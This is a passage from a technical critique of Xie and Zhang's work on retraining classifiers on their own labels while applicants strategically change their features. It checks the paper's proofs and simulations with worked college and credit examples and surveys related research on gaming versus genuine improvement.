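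The average label at a given feature value can fall from one round to the next, although they also argue that it can't, because responding never makes anyone less qualified. It can fall because the model's hard labels are 0 for everyone below the cut-off, including those who are qualified. At a feature value of 0.3, the average label starts at 0.30. After one round, 2,000 model labels have been added to 2,100 human ones, and the average there has dropped to about 0.15.

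The most important gap is in Lemma G.1, which is meant to show that a rise in the positive share implies a lower cut-off. The overall share can rise because the average label goes up at some feature value, or because people move to feature values where the average label is already higher. Xie and Zhang rule out the second cause, arguing that each classifier is at least as lenient as the one before, so it can't draw applicants to higher feature values than they reached last time.

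That doesn't work at t = 2, when the training set includes people who moved for the first time. In the evenly spread example, the positive share rises from 0.50 to 0.65 in that round. Over half of the rise comes from people having moved, and most of the rest comes from extra positive labels at or above 0.5, where the model was already accepting everyone.

The average label can rise without changing a decision. At 0.3, the average goes up slightly at t = 2, from 0.154 to 0.157, because a few more human labels arrive and no new zeros do, but the college still rejects anyone at 0.3. The cut-off falls only if an average crosses the threshold, and the lemma doesn't prove that one does.

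The proof of Proposition 3.4, which covers a college that adds no new human labels, has a similar problem. Xie and Zhang argue that acceptance cannot settle below 1, because people would then have to stop changing their features, which cannot happen while some still gain by moving up. But acceptance can settle while people keep moving. With the perfectly fitting model, a new group of applicants moves up to 0.5 every year, the college accepts 95% of them every year, and nothing else changes.

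At the opposite extreme, where human labels vastly outnumber model labels, they say that acceptance stays at a_0. This leaves out the applicants' response, which would bring acceptance to 0.95 in the same example. Even if they were right about both extremes, that would not show that a college with a small but positive share of human labels ends up exactly where a college with none does.

### Fitting a straight line

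The drift can still occur, since most models do not fit their data perfectly. After one round in the evenly spread example, the hard labels make the average training label jump from about 0.26 just below the cut-off to about 0.74 just above it. Logistic regression fits a smooth curve, so it cannot reproduce this jump, even if it fitted the human labels well.

To keep the arithmetic simple, the college in this example fits the straight line with the smallest total squared distance from the labels, and accepts anyone whose score on the line is at least one half. Everything else follows Xie and Zhang's procedure, with N = 2,000 and K = 100, and the applicants are the same as in the evenly spread example. The first four rounds, again ignoring random variation, are as follows.

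| t | Positive share of training set | Cut-off | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.37 | 1.00 |

At t = 2, the training set gains 900 applicants who raised their feature value to exactly 0.5, all with positive labels. The old line gave them a score of only one half, so fitting their labels better raises the line, which then crosses one half at a lower feature value. By t = 3, applicants are preparing for a cut-off of 0.41, which everyone can reach.

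Acceptance doesn't rise between t = 1 and t = 2, even though the cut-off has fallen. The applicants at t = 2 prepared for a cut-off of 0.50, so none of them were between 0.41 and 0.50 to benefit from the change. A lower cut-off increases acceptance one round later, once people have responded to it. The strict increase in Theorem 3.3 therefore fails here too.

With real samples, the second cut-off, at t = 1, equals the first only on average. In about half of all runs, random variation puts it slightly above the first. Everyone who moved just misses it in those runs, so acceptance is near 0.50 instead of 0.95. The college labels those people unqualified, which pushes the cut-off up to about 0.53 at t = 2. The next applicants prepared for a cut-off of about 0.50, so they miss it as well, and acceptance falls to about 0.47. In the other half of the runs, acceptance stays at 0.95. Average acceptance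 over many runs therefore drops from about 0.72 to about 0.71 instead of rising.

In this example, the drift depends on the combination of hard labels, people who have moved, and a model that smooths over the jump. We can remove these one at a time.

- If people do not move, the hard labels only make the line steeper, and the cut-off stays at 0.5.
- If the college uses sampled labels, a person at 0.5 gets a positive label half the time. The average label at every feature value still equals the feature, so the original line continues to fit perfectly, however many people have moved.
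- If the model can fit a jump, the cut-off stays where it is, by the argument about averages.

Logistic regression smooths much as the straight line does. Xie and Zhang use it in all their simulations, so the drift they observe there does not depend on the faulty proof.

### Evidence from other kinds of retraining

Covariate shift is a change in how common different features are while the link between features and labels stays the same. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that ordinary fitting handles such a shift as well as any method can if the model can represent the true link. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) explains that a model that is too constrained may fit well only in some regions, so its errors depend on where the data lies. The college's smooth curve is too constrained to match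 the jump that the hard labels introduce. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) names users adapting to a model as one cause of shifting data, and describes the theory of how such shifts interact with over-constrained models as fairly immature.

Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, reached similar conditions with the opposite goal, because they wanted their model to move. In one task, the model had to keep recognising handwritten digits as they gradually rotated, by up to 60 degrees. At each stage, the current model labelled a batch of slightly more rotated digits, and the next model trained on those labels.

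They show that a model can easily get stuck. When it trains only on its own hard labels, its predictions already match every label, so keeping the same boundary is an optimal solution. Something else has to move the boundary. In Kumar and colleagues' work this is regularization, which restrains the model during training, for instance by limiting the size of its weights. If the labels are instead the model's own probabilities, which are the averages of the college's sampled labels, the model already minimises its loss and may never change.

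The experiments supported this. On the rotating digits, a regularized model with hard labels reached 84% accuracy, compared with 46% without regularization and 44% with probabilities as labels. More data didn't remove the need for regularization. With 2,000 images at each angle, accuracy was 93% with regularization and 56% without. With 20,000 images, it was 87% and 55%.

A rotated seven is still a seven, so moving the boundary to follow it corrects the classifier. But an applicant who moves from 0.3 to 0.5 has only a 50% chance of being qualified, and the hard label treats her as certainly qualified. The conditions that help a digit classifier keep up with its data can therefore make the college's classifier too lenient.

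### When the drift goes the other way

The straight-line figures so far all use a threshold of one half. Suppose a more selective college requires a score of 0.7. Its first cut-off is then 0.70, and it accepts 30% of applicants. The first batch of hard labels has fewer positives than the human labels, which lowers the line. The cut-off therefore rises to 0.76 by t = 1, before the training data includes anyone who moved.

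The applicants at t = 1 prepared for a cut-off of 0.70, so all those who moved to 0.70 fail. The college then labels them unqualified and adds them to its training data, where the many negative labels lower the line further. The cut-off rises to 0.90 at t = 2 and passes 1 at t = 3. Acceptance falls from 0.30 to 0.24, then to 0.10, and then to zero.

This is consistent with the toy loop, which also starts at 0.70. In the toy loop, people respond to the classifier that judges them, so everyone who moves gets a positive label. Here, the cut-off is rising, and the delay leaves people who move just short of it.

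A logistic curve first moves in the same direction. With the same applicants and a threshold of 0.7, its cut-off rises from about 0.66 to about 0.70 in the first round, which is enough to reject everyone who moved. Xie and Zhang place no restriction on the threshold in Theorem 3.3, but with a model this smooth, a high threshold can make positive decisions rarer.

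## Why the truly qualified share can fall

In Xie and Zhang's model, nobody becomes less qualified by preparing. The qualification rate is therefore the rate the population started with, plus whatever improvement people make to reach the cut-off:

q_t = q_0 + I_t

I_t is the average rise in people's chance of being qualified, counting those who do not move as zero. Xie and Zhang point out that it depends on how many people move and how much each gains. A falling cut-off can change both.

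People who could already reach the old cut-off need to improve less when it falls. Suppose that in the toy loop, with people spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a reach of 0.30, someone at x is qualified with probability x². An applicant at 0.5 then has a 0.25 chance of being qualified. If the cut-off is 0.70, she moves up to it and her chance rises to 0.49. If the cut-off is 0.40, she already passes, so she stays put and her chance remains 0.25.

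The lower cut-off also brings in people who had no hope before. An applicant at 0.2 cannot reach 0.70, but she can reach 0.40, which raises her chance from 0.04 to 0.16. She gains 0.12, half of the 0.24 that the applicant at 0.5 no longer gains. Over the whole population, the toy loop gives these figures:

| Cut-off | Share of people who move | Average gain among them | Qualification rate |
|---|---|---|---|
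| Before anyone responds | 0% | none | 0.333 |
| 0.70 | 30% | 0.180 | 0.387 |
| 0.55 | 30% | 0.135 | 0.374 |
| 0.40 | 30% | 0.090 | 0.360 |
| 0.25 | 25% | 0.042 | 0.344 |

The rate falls most of the way back from its first-response peak, though never below 0.333.

People put in almost as much effort even as they improve less. If effort grows with the square of the distance moved, those who move put in effort worth a third of the value of acceptance on average. This comes to 0.10 per person in the whole population at each of the first three cut-offs, but at the third it produces half as much improvement as at the first.

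### Theorem 3.5

Xie and Zhang's Theorem 3.5 gives conditions under which the decline is certain:

q_{t+1} ≤ q_t for every t ≥ 1

The conditions require two curves to be convex over the range of features that the first classifier rejects, meaning that their slopes never decrease as x increases. The curves are F(x), the share of people whose feature is at most x, and P(1|x), the chance that someone with feature x is qualified.

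The slope of F is the density of people, so if F is convex, people are at least as common just below a high cut-off as just below a lower one. If P(1|x) is convex, the same increase in x raises someone's chance of being qualified at least as much near the first cut-off as further down. The toy loop meets both conditions. Xie and Zhang also mention Beta(α, 1) distributions with α above 1, which meet the first condition because higher feature values are more common, and chances that rise in a straight line, which meet the second.

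With one feature, the conditions are less restrictive than they sound, because they apply only below the first cut-off. A bell curve gets denser up to its peak, and an S-shaped probability curve gets steeper up to its midpoint. A college meets the conditions if its first cut-off is at or below both points, which is usually not the case for a very selective college.

The proof is short for a single feature. Write p for the density, r for the reach and c for the cut-off, and shorten P(1|x) to P(x). Everyone who moves starts at some distance s below the cut-off, so the total improvement is

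I(c) = ∫ p(c − s) · [P(c) − P(c − s)] ds, for s from 0 to r

As the cut-off c falls, the density p(c − s) cannot rise, because people are no more common further down the scale. The gain P(c) − P(c − s) cannot rise either, because the curve is no steeper there. The integral therefore cannot increase. Once c is less than one reach from the bottom of the scale, fewer people are left below it, which reduces the total further.

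This argument holds only if the cut-off never rises. Xie and Zhang take that from Theorem 3.3, whose proof has gaps. If a perfectly fitting model keeps the cut-off fixed, q stays at its first-response level and the inequality becomes an equality. In the straight-line model's example, where the chance of being qualified is x and the reach is 0.45, q does fall, from 0.60 to 0.57 by the time applicants respond to a cut-off of 0.37.

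With two features, the theorem can fail even if the cut-off does fall. Xie and Zhang's proof matches each person who moves in one round with someone who moved in the previous round, was of a type at least as common, and gained at least as much. With two features, there may be no such person.

Suppose two features are spread evenly over a square, each running from 0 to 1, and the chance of being qualified is their average. Xie and Zhang use this population in a simulation and count it as meeting their conditions. The college first requires an average of 0.75, and people can raise their average by up to 0.1. The cut-off runs across a corner of the square, and at most 12% of people are close enough to move. If the cut-off later falls to 0.5, it runs along the diagonal, where 18% can move. Either way, those who move raise their chance of being qualified by a mean of about 0.05, so q goes up slightly,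 from at most 0.506 to 0.509.

### When a lower cut-off helps

The result in the toy loop also depends on the curve. If the chance of being qualified is x instead of x², equal increases in x raise that chance equally. The improvement is 0.045 at cut-offs of 0.70, 0.55 and 0.40, so q stays at 0.545. q drops to 0.531 only at 0.25, where the cut-off is lower than the reach and too few people are left below it.

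If the chance of being qualified is √x, early improvements raise it the most. Moving from 0.10 to 0.40 adds 0.32, while moving from 0.40 to 0.70 adds 0.20. With the same four cut-offs, q is about 0.696, 0.701, 0.709 and 0.708, compared with 0.667 before anyone responds. This curve is plausible, since the first months of studying a subject may well teach more than the last. But it implies a demanding college, because someone at 0.70 is qualified with probability 0.84 under √x, compared with 0.49 under x².

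The number of people just below the cut-off matters in the same way. Suppose test scores follow a bell curve and people can raise theirs by half a standard deviation. If the cut-off is two standard deviations above the mean, about 4% of people are below it but able to reach it. If the cut-off falls to one standard deviation above the mean, that share rises to about 15%. A highly selective institution that becomes a little more lenient could therefore lead many more people to try to raise their scores.

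Economists have found a similar dependence in rating schemes. *Incentivizing Agents through Ratings* (2024) starts from a scheme that reveals everyone's exact quality and adds a threshold at one point. People just below the threshold invest less because they settle for the lower rating, while people just above it invest more to set themselves apart. The loss and the gain are equal before weighting by the number of people on each side, so adding the threshold raises average quality where the density of people is rising and lowers it where the density is falling.

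*Algorithmic Decision-Making under Agents with Persistent Improvement* (2024), which Xie and Zhang wrote with Xuwei Tan, models improvement that takes time to bring benefits. People who are too far from the acceptance threshold do not begin, so a lower threshold leads more people to improve. The paper gives the example of companies that offer internships at a lower standard before offering full-time jobs.

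*Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* reaches the opposite result for firms that anticipate how people will respond. Under several assumptions about scores and costs, such a firm sets a higher threshold than a firm that does not, and more people improve if the cost of improving is low enough. Unqualified people can't reach the higher threshold just by manipulating their scores, so they have to improve to be accepted.

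These results are compatible, because the models place different people near the cut-off and give them different options. For a real institution, one would need to know how many people are just below the current cut-off, how many are just below the lower one, and what each group would gain. Even where q rises at first, it would return to its starting rate if the cut-off fell to the bottom of the scale, because nobody would then need to improve.

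### When people only game

So far, every change of features has been a real improvement. If people only game the classifier, I_t is zero and q stays at its starting rate. In the toy loop with x², q is 0.333 in every round, while the acceptance rate rises from 0.60 to 1.00 exactly as before.

The acceptance rate is the same whether or not the effort was real, because the training data doesn't depend on it. Hard labels record the college's own decisions, and the human labels describe people as they were before they prepared. If half of those who moved were gaming, the data would be the same, but q would fall from 0.360 to 0.339 instead of from 0.387 to 0.344.

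Whether people's effort makes them more qualified depends partly on which features the classifier uses. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes features that cause the outcome from features that are only correlated with it. In its loan example, a higher income helps someone repay. Education may predict repayment only because both depend on social background, in which case a borrower who gets more education to qualify for the loan is no more likely to repay it.

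A classifier restricted to causal features can provably end up with no errors if unobserved factors, such as background, can change the outcome only within a limited range of those features, and if people will change their features enough to get above that range. The classifier then sets its cut-off above the range, so everyone who reaches it is certain to be qualified. If a college let that cut-off drift down into the range, it would again be accepting people who might not be qualified.

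*How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025) compares the effort a theoretical model predicts with the effort language models choose when they play the applicant. Qualifications rise by exactly as much as scores in a school setting where every feature is causal, but often by much less in other settings.

A lender can learn which features people game if it sees whether they later repay. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) studies advice to applicants on how to raise their scores. An applicant may follow it by opening dummy credit card accounts, which doesn't improve her ability to repay. In the paper's setup, the lender knows how each feature affects the others and the outcome, and retrains on people's outcomes after they respond to the advice. The retrained models give people less reason to game, but the college doesn't have such outcomes to retrain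 on.

Choosing the right criteria can be hard even for an institution that knows exactly how people will respond. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) considers a decision-maker who picks a set of criteria. Each person then takes the easiest action that satisfies them, which may be a real improvement or gaming. Finding the criteria that accept as many qualified people as possible and no unqualified ones is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently.

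### What makes improvement worth the cost

When people can pass either by improving or by gaming the classifier, they will improve only if they find it worth the effort. If the decision happens only once and gaming takes less effort, they will game. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026) shows how this changes when the same person faces a series of tests. Skill she acquires for one test partly carries over to the next, but she has to fake her results anew each time.

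Let c⁺ be the cost of one unit of improvement and c⁻ the cost of one unit of gaming. A share γ of a person's skill survives to the next test, and she values a reward one period away at β times its present value. A unit of improvement now saves her γ units later, which is worth βγc⁺ today. Its effective cost is therefore (1 − βγ)c⁺, and nobody ever improves if

(1 − βγ)c⁺ > c⁻

If β and γ are both 0.8, improvement can be worthwhile only if it takes less than about 2.8 times as much effort as gaming. Improvement is more likely to be worthwhile in lending, where people apply repeatedly, than at a college, where most people apply only once.

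Even when this condition is met, whether people improve also depends on the threshold. In their two-level version, passing further raises a person's skill, for instance because a promoted student gets more attention from teachers. If the threshold is low enough for that boost to sustain her, she will cover at least part of the distance by gaming. If it is very high, she will game or give up, because keeping her skill at that level takes too much effort. In between, people improve if they are close enough to the threshold. A falling threshold could therefore lead some people to game instead of improving, which would lower q by more than Xie and Zhang's model allows.

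Skills also decay in this model, and someone who stops trying can eventually lose all of them, so q could fall below the starting rate. Xie and Zhang avoid this because each round brings a new group of people who start where the last group started.

An institution that relies on these incentives has to judge people accurately. In one simulation by Huang and colleagues, an institution that overestimated γ by 10% set thresholds that were too ambitious, and everyone ended up gaming. In *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026), the same three researchers show that people who look only one step ahead always game when that takes less effort than improving. Under some decision rules, completely unqualified people can then reach very high levels.

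Even real improvement leaves many people unqualified. Shrivastava and colleagues work out how often it succeeds. If someone was unqualified at x and moves to z, the probability that she becomes qualified is

[P(1|z) − P(1|x)] / [1 − P(1|x)]

Consider someone whose chance of being qualified rises from 0.3 to 0.5. If she was unqualified before, the chance that she is now qualified is 0.2 / 0.7, or 29%, so she is probably still unqualified.

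Shrivastava and colleagues count such cases in simulations on US income records. An ordinary classifier led 4,091 people to change their features, and 1,330 of them became qualified. A classifier trained to account for improvement led 2,640 people to change, and 2,310 of them became qualified. They also show that, with a single feature, the best classifier of this kind sets its cut-off at least as high as one that ignores people's responses, whereas the retraining loop lowers it.

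### The gap between acceptance and qualification

When acceptance rises and qualification falls, the gap between them can grow quickly. In the toy loop with x², the decision gap Δ grows from 0.21 to 0.38, 0.54 and 0.66 over the four rounds. If everyone is gaming, it grows from 0.27 to 0.67. By the last round the college accepts every applicant, about two thirds of whom are unqualified.

Xie and Zhang's Theorem 3.6 describes how the gap changes under the conditions of Theorem 3.5, starting from t = 1. It depends on annotator bias, μ:

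- If the annotators are unbiased (μ = 0) or generous (μ > 0), the gap increases over time.
- If they are strict (μ < 0), the gap either keeps decreasing or decreases at first and then increases.

Generous annotators make the college accept too many people from the start, and the loop adds to the excess. Strict annotators make it accept too few at first, but as the cut-off falls, the acceptance rate rises toward the qualification rate, so the loop partly offsets the annotators' strictness. If the loop continues, the acceptance rate passes the qualification rate and the gap grows again. Xie and Zhang note that a bias one would normally want to remove can therefore help the decision-maker for a while.

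A variant of the toy loop shows all three cases. In this variant, the chance of being qualified is x, the threshold is 0.5 and the reach is 0.10. With unbiased annotators, the first cut-off is 0.50. It is 0.70 with strict annotators, who mark people down by 0.2 where possible, and 0.30 with generous annotators, who mark people up by the same amount where possible. The cut-off then falls by 0.05 per round, and q is 0.505 throughout.

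| Annotators | First cut-off | Acceptance, rounds 1 to 4 | Decision gap, rounds 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.70 | 0.40, 0.45, 0.50, 0.55 | 0.105, 0.055, 0.005, 0.045 |
| Unbiased | 0.50 | 0.60, 0.65, 0.70, 0.75 | 0.095, 0.145, 0.195, 0.245 |
| Generous | 0.30 | 0.80, 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 | 0.295, 0.345, 0.395, 0.445 |

However, the theorem's result for strict annotators does not always hold. In their proof, Xie and Zhang compare acceptance with qualification at t = 0, before anyone has responded, but the theorem starts at t = 1. The first response can close the whole shortfall. With the same strict annotators and a reach of 0.30, acceptance is already 0.60 in round 1 and q is 0.545. The gap then grows from 0.055 to 0.205 in the next round, without shrinking first.

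Starting at t = 0 does less harm when annotators are unbiased or generous. Each person who adapts and is accepted adds one acceptance but, on average, less than one qualified person. So if the acceptance rate exceeded the qualified share before people first responded, the gap will be wider afterwards.

But acceptance does not always start ahead of qualification, even when annotators are unbiased. Xie and Zhang's proof again treats the first acceptance rate as equal to the average human label, which leaves out the college's threshold. Suppose the annotators are unbiased but the college accepts only people who score at least 0.70, so that this is its first cut-off. With a reach of 0.10, the toy loop then gives the figures in the "strict" row, where the gap shrinks for two rounds even though μ is zero. Whether the gap shrinks depends on whether acceptance is below qualification after people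 have responded, and annotator bias is only one factor in that.

The theorem also needs the cut-off to fall, because otherwise the gap stays constant after the first response.

The gap also doesn't reflect errors that cancel out. In round 3 of the "strict" row, the gap is only 0.005, yet the classifier accepts unqualified people who make up 12% of the population and rejects qualified people who make up 12.5%.

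## What the simulations show

Xie and Zhang simulated the loop for five populations, two invented and three built from real records. They split each population into two groups and trained a separate classifier for each group. The annotators were usually generous to one group and strict with the other. This section uses the two groups only to compare positive and negative annotator bias (μ).

The standard settings are N = 2,000, K = 100 and B = 5, and the loop runs for 15 rounds. The classifier is a logistic regression fitted by stochastic gradient descent, which takes the examples in random order and adjusts the model after each one. Because both the samples and the fitting are random, Xie and Zhang average their curves over many runs.

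| Population | Features the classifier uses | Annotator bias | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Two, spread evenly between 0 and 1 | ±0.1 | 100 |
| Gaussian | Two, each on a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5 | ±0.1 | 100 |
| German Credit | Ten of the 19 in the records | ±0.05 or ±0.06 | 100 |
| Credit Approval | Two from the records | ±0.1 | 50 |
| ACSIncome | Two that a neural network computes from 53 | Positive and negative | 10 |

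In the uniform population, someone's chance of being qualified is the average of her two features. In the Gaussian one, it is an S-shaped function of their sum.

The German Credit data holds 1,000 records. Xie and Zhang fit a smooth distribution to them and draw as many simulated borrowers from it as they need. Each borrower's label comes from a logistic curve fitted to all 19 features, so it depends partly on nine features that the classifier never uses. (Two versions of the paper give different sizes for the annotator bias.)

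The Credit Approval simulation uses a distribution fitted to each feature, separately for qualified and unqualified people. "Qualified" means that the person's credit application succeeded, so the true label is a lender's past decision and does not show whether the person would have repaid.

ACSIncome has over 150,000 records, and the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. People in this simulation respond by changing the two numbers the neural network produces. It is hard to say what a real person would have to do to change them.

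### Which assumptions the data break

Xie and Zhang say that only the uniform population meets all their assumptions. The Gaussian and German Credit populations violate the convexity conditions of the theorem on falling qualification. Credit Approval violates both those conditions and the more basic assumptions. Its human-labeled features don't follow the same distribution as the population, a logistic curve fits the data poorly, and a higher feature value does not always mean a better chance of being qualified. The last violation is slight. For one group, the fitted curves imply that the chance of being qualified falls as the first feature goes from 0 to about 0.07, and rises after that.

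Strictly, all five populations break the assumption that the model can fit its training data perfectly, because logistic regression can't reproduce the jump that hard labels create at the cut-off. The simulations therefore don't directly test the theorems.

### The main pattern

The results are plotted as curves without tables of values, so they mainly show whether each quantity rises or falls. On the uniform, Gaussian and German Credit data, Xie and Zhang report that a rises steadily for both groups and that q falls from t = 1 onward. The decision gap Δ changes differently in the two groups, and can reach a minimum after a few rounds and then grow again.

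Credit Approval and ACSIncome show similar trends, but the Credit Approval results vary more between runs, which Xie and Zhang attribute to the broken assumptions. Their error bars show one standard deviation, and they expect much lower standard errors with more runs. More runs would make the average more precise but would not reduce the variation between runs.

### A check on the acceptance curves

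Xie and Zhang treat the first acceptance rate as if it were the average score in their proofs, so the plotted *a* could be either number. The Gaussian settings are simple enough that both can be calculated.

If the annotators are unbiased and the threshold is one half, the first cut-off is the line where the two features sum to zero, and half of the population is above it. People's distance from this line follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, and their reach is 0.447, so about 31% of the population is below the line but close enough to move up to it. If they all pass, the acceptance rate rises from 0.50 to 0.81.

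The people who move raise their chance of being qualified to 0.5, an average gain of about 7 percentage points. This lifts q only from 0.50 to 0.52, so Δ jumps to 0.29. If the model estimated everyone's chance correctly, the average score would also be 0.52, and a gap based on average scores would be zero.

The same calculation for biased annotators gives the following figures after the first response, assuming that the scores match the human labels.

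| Annotator bias | Accepted before response | Accepted after | q after | Gap using decisions | Gap using average scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| −0.1 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Two of Xie and Zhang's results fit the last column much better than the one before it. When they train on human labels alone, from generous annotators, Δ reflects only the annotators' bias. When they use sampled labels, a differs from q by roughly that bias, in the same direction. With hard decisions, the gap for the generously treated group would be about four times the bias. Even if half of the people who moved narrowly missed the new cut-off, the gap would be 0.31.

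The plot axes support the same conclusion. One Gaussian plot shows Δ for a generously treated group with sampled labels and K/N = 0.1. The highest mark on its Δ axis is 0.20, so a gap of 0.31 would not fit.

The curves therefore appear to show average scores, or something close to them, although the paper defines *a* in terms of decisions. This is an inference from the reported results, and it would also explain why the curves approach 1 so slowly. Suppose half of the human labels are positive, *K* is zero, and the model accepts everyone from round 1 onward. The training labels would still be only 90% positive at *t* = 9 and 98% positive at *t* = 49, because the early negative labels stay in the data.

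### What a rising average score can show

If the curves show average scores, they are weaker evidence that the classifier is becoming more lenient, because the average score, like the share of positive labels, can rise while the cut-off stays the same.

If the cut-off for the Gaussian group with strict annotators never moved and everyone who reached it passed, the model would accept 63% of people in every round from t = 1. The positive share of the training labels would rise from 0.34 at t = 1 to 0.57 at t = 10, passing q = 0.53 at about t = 5. If the average score follows the labels, Δ would shrink and then grow, as in the theorem on the decision gap, without any change in who can get in.

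The curves for q are more informative here, because q depends on where people have to move to. With the Gaussian settings, q is highest when the cut-off is at a feature sum of about 0.4. Generous annotators put the first cut-off at about −0.4, so from there q moves in the same direction as the cut-off. The fall in q that Xie and Zhang report for this group is therefore good evidence that its cut-off fell.

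The fall is small, though. The first response raises q for this group from 0.500 to about 0.513, and q can't go below its starting value, so the later decline is at most 1.3 percentage points. In the uniform population with unbiased annotators, the first response raises q to about 0.56, so q could later fall by up to 6 points.

The strict annotators put their group's first cut-off close to 0.4, where q is highest. Since q falls whichever way the cut-off moves from there, a fall in q does not show which way it moved.

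For this group, following the written procedure without random variation raises the logistic cut-off slightly in the first retraining, from a feature sum of about 0.43 to about 0.45. Everyone who moved up to the old cut-off then fails, as at the selective college with a threshold of 0.7. A shift this small could go the other way in an individual run, so it doesn't prove that the reported rise in *a* is wrong. But the result for this group may depend on details such as how the program treats someone exactly at the previous round's cut-off.

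### Removing one half of the loop

Three variations each remove something that the drift might need.

In the first, people do not respond to the classifier. Xie and Zhang find that a, q and Δ are much more stable, which suggests that self-labeling alone doesn't cause most of the change, though it can still cause some. In the Gaussian group with generous annotators, 60% of the human labels are positive, but the first model accepts 72% of people. Adding that model's hard labels to the training data would raise the average score even if nobody responded to the classifier.

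In the second, people respond but humans provide all the training labels. Xie and Zhang describe this as K/N = 1, which would normally mean equal numbers of human and model labels, but they also say that every training example is human-labeled. They run it on the uniform and Gaussian populations with generous annotators. The gap between a and q stays fairly constant, so people's responses alone don't widen it from round to round.

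The third keeps both the responses and the model labels but replaces hard labels with sampled ones. In the uniform, Gaussian and German Credit populations, this stabilizes a, q and Δ at K/N ratios of 0, 0.05 and 0.1. The annotators' bias remains because the model keeps learning it from the human labels.

These runs support the explanation that the drift comes from combining hard labels with people who adapt to the classifier. They do not test whether the drift also requires a model that smooths over the jump at the cut-off. That test would need a classifier that can fit the jump, and even in the ACSIncome experiment the neural network only produces the features. Xie and Zhang also report no runs with different thresholds, although a high threshold can reverse the drift.

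### More human labels

Xie and Zhang also vary K/N, which isolates the effect of the mix of new labels. They use ratios of 0, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.3 for the uniform, Gaussian and German Credit populations. At 0.3, humans supply 23% of the labels added each round, compared with 5% in the standard settings. At every ratio, a still rises and q still falls.

No ratio in this range stops the drift, so we can't tell from the runs how many human labels would be enough. It's also hard to tell whether the classifier would end up accepting everyone. If half of the human labels are negative and K/N is 0.3, at most about 88% of the training labels can be positive in the long run, even if the model accepts every applicant. So an average score could level off well below 1 even when the acceptance rate is already 1.

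To test the claim that acceptance tends to 1, Xie and Zhang run the loop for longer with K = 0, up to about 20 rounds for the uniform population and about 50 for the Gaussian and German Credit ones. Acceptance, a, gets close to 1 after tens of rounds. This supports the claim for a decision-maker who adds no human labels after the start. The proposition also covers small but positive K/N, which these runs do not test.

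### Forgetting old data

In another variation, the decision-maker trains only on the latest batch of labels. This cuts the human share of the data at t = 1 from about half to 5%. Xie and Zhang try this on the uniform and Gaussian populations and find similar trends, so the drift does not depend on labels accumulating over many rounds.

They still recommend keeping old data, partly because it covers feature values that the current applicants don't have. This matters most just below the cut-off, where people have moved away.

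### Different costs and noisy responses

Two variations change how people respond, but neither changes it very much.

Xie and Zhang find the same trends in the uniform and Gaussian populations when the entries of B are 3 and 6 instead of 5 for both features. People then rely more on the feature that is easier to change. When the cut-off depends on the sum of the two features, as it does at the start in both populations, they can raise that sum by up to 0.71, compared with 0.63 in the standard settings. About as many people can reach the cut-off in both cases, so the results should be similar. A tenfold difference between the entries would be a harder test of whether the drift depends on how far people can move.

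In the noisy version, people see the classifier's decision plus a random error. This error has a standard deviation of 0.1, according to the appendix. The trends are again similar for the uniform, Gaussian and German Credit populations.

The errors are in people's estimates of what acceptance is worth. Someone who overestimates it by 0.1 has a reach of 0.47, and someone who underestimates it by 0.1 has a reach of 0.42, compared with the usual 0.45. Anyone who moves still knows where the cut-off is and stops there. Real applicants are more likely to be wrong about the cut-off. Some would then stop short and others would go further than they needed to, so fewer people would gather at a single point. These runs provide little evidence about how the loop behaves in that case.

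### Simulated people

In every experiment, including those on real credit and income records, a formula determines how people respond. In Xie and Zhang's experiment on the German Credit data, the program moves borrowers to the cut-off by the best-response rule and assumes that they really improve. None of the real borrowers in the data changed their finances in response to the classifier.

The real records therefore make the starting population more realistic, but they provide no evidence about how many people would respond, how much they would change or whether they would become better borrowers. That last question matters most for q, which would be flat if the borrowers had only gamed the classifier.

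## Ways to stabilise the loop

In the straight-line example, the cut-off falls because of a combination of hard labels, people who have moved up to the cut-off, and a model too smooth to fit the jump there. The college can hardly stop people from preparing, but changing how it labels them costs nothing.

### Sampled labels

In what Xie and Zhang call the refined retraining process, the college replaces hard labels with labels drawn at random according to each applicant's score. Its admission decisions stay the same. With a threshold of one half, the college still admits an applicant with a score of 0.6, but there is a 40% chance that she enters the training data as unqualified.

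Their Proposition D.2 states that the average training label at every feature value then stays equal to the average human label, D(1|x). The proof works by induction:

1. At t = 0, all the labels are human, so the model's score at x is D(1|x).
2. At t = 1, the college draws labels from these scores. At each x, the new model labels and the human labels have the same average, so mixing them changes nothing.
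3. If the data average D(1|x) in one round, the scores do too, and so do the labels that the college draws from them for the next round.

The proof assumes a model that fits its data perfectly, but on average the result also holds for a logistic regression that fits badly. The first model is the best available fit to the original human labels, and also to new ones, because they describe the same population. It is also the best fit to labels sampled from its own scores, however people's features are distributed. The first model therefore remains the best fit to the whole data set, which may be why sampled labels kept the simulations stable even though the classifier was always a logistic regression.

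Refined retraining preserves what the classifier learned from the human labels, including their errors. If annotators overstate everyone's chance of being qualified by 0.1, every later model will too. Xie and Zhang acknowledge that the process cannot correct this.

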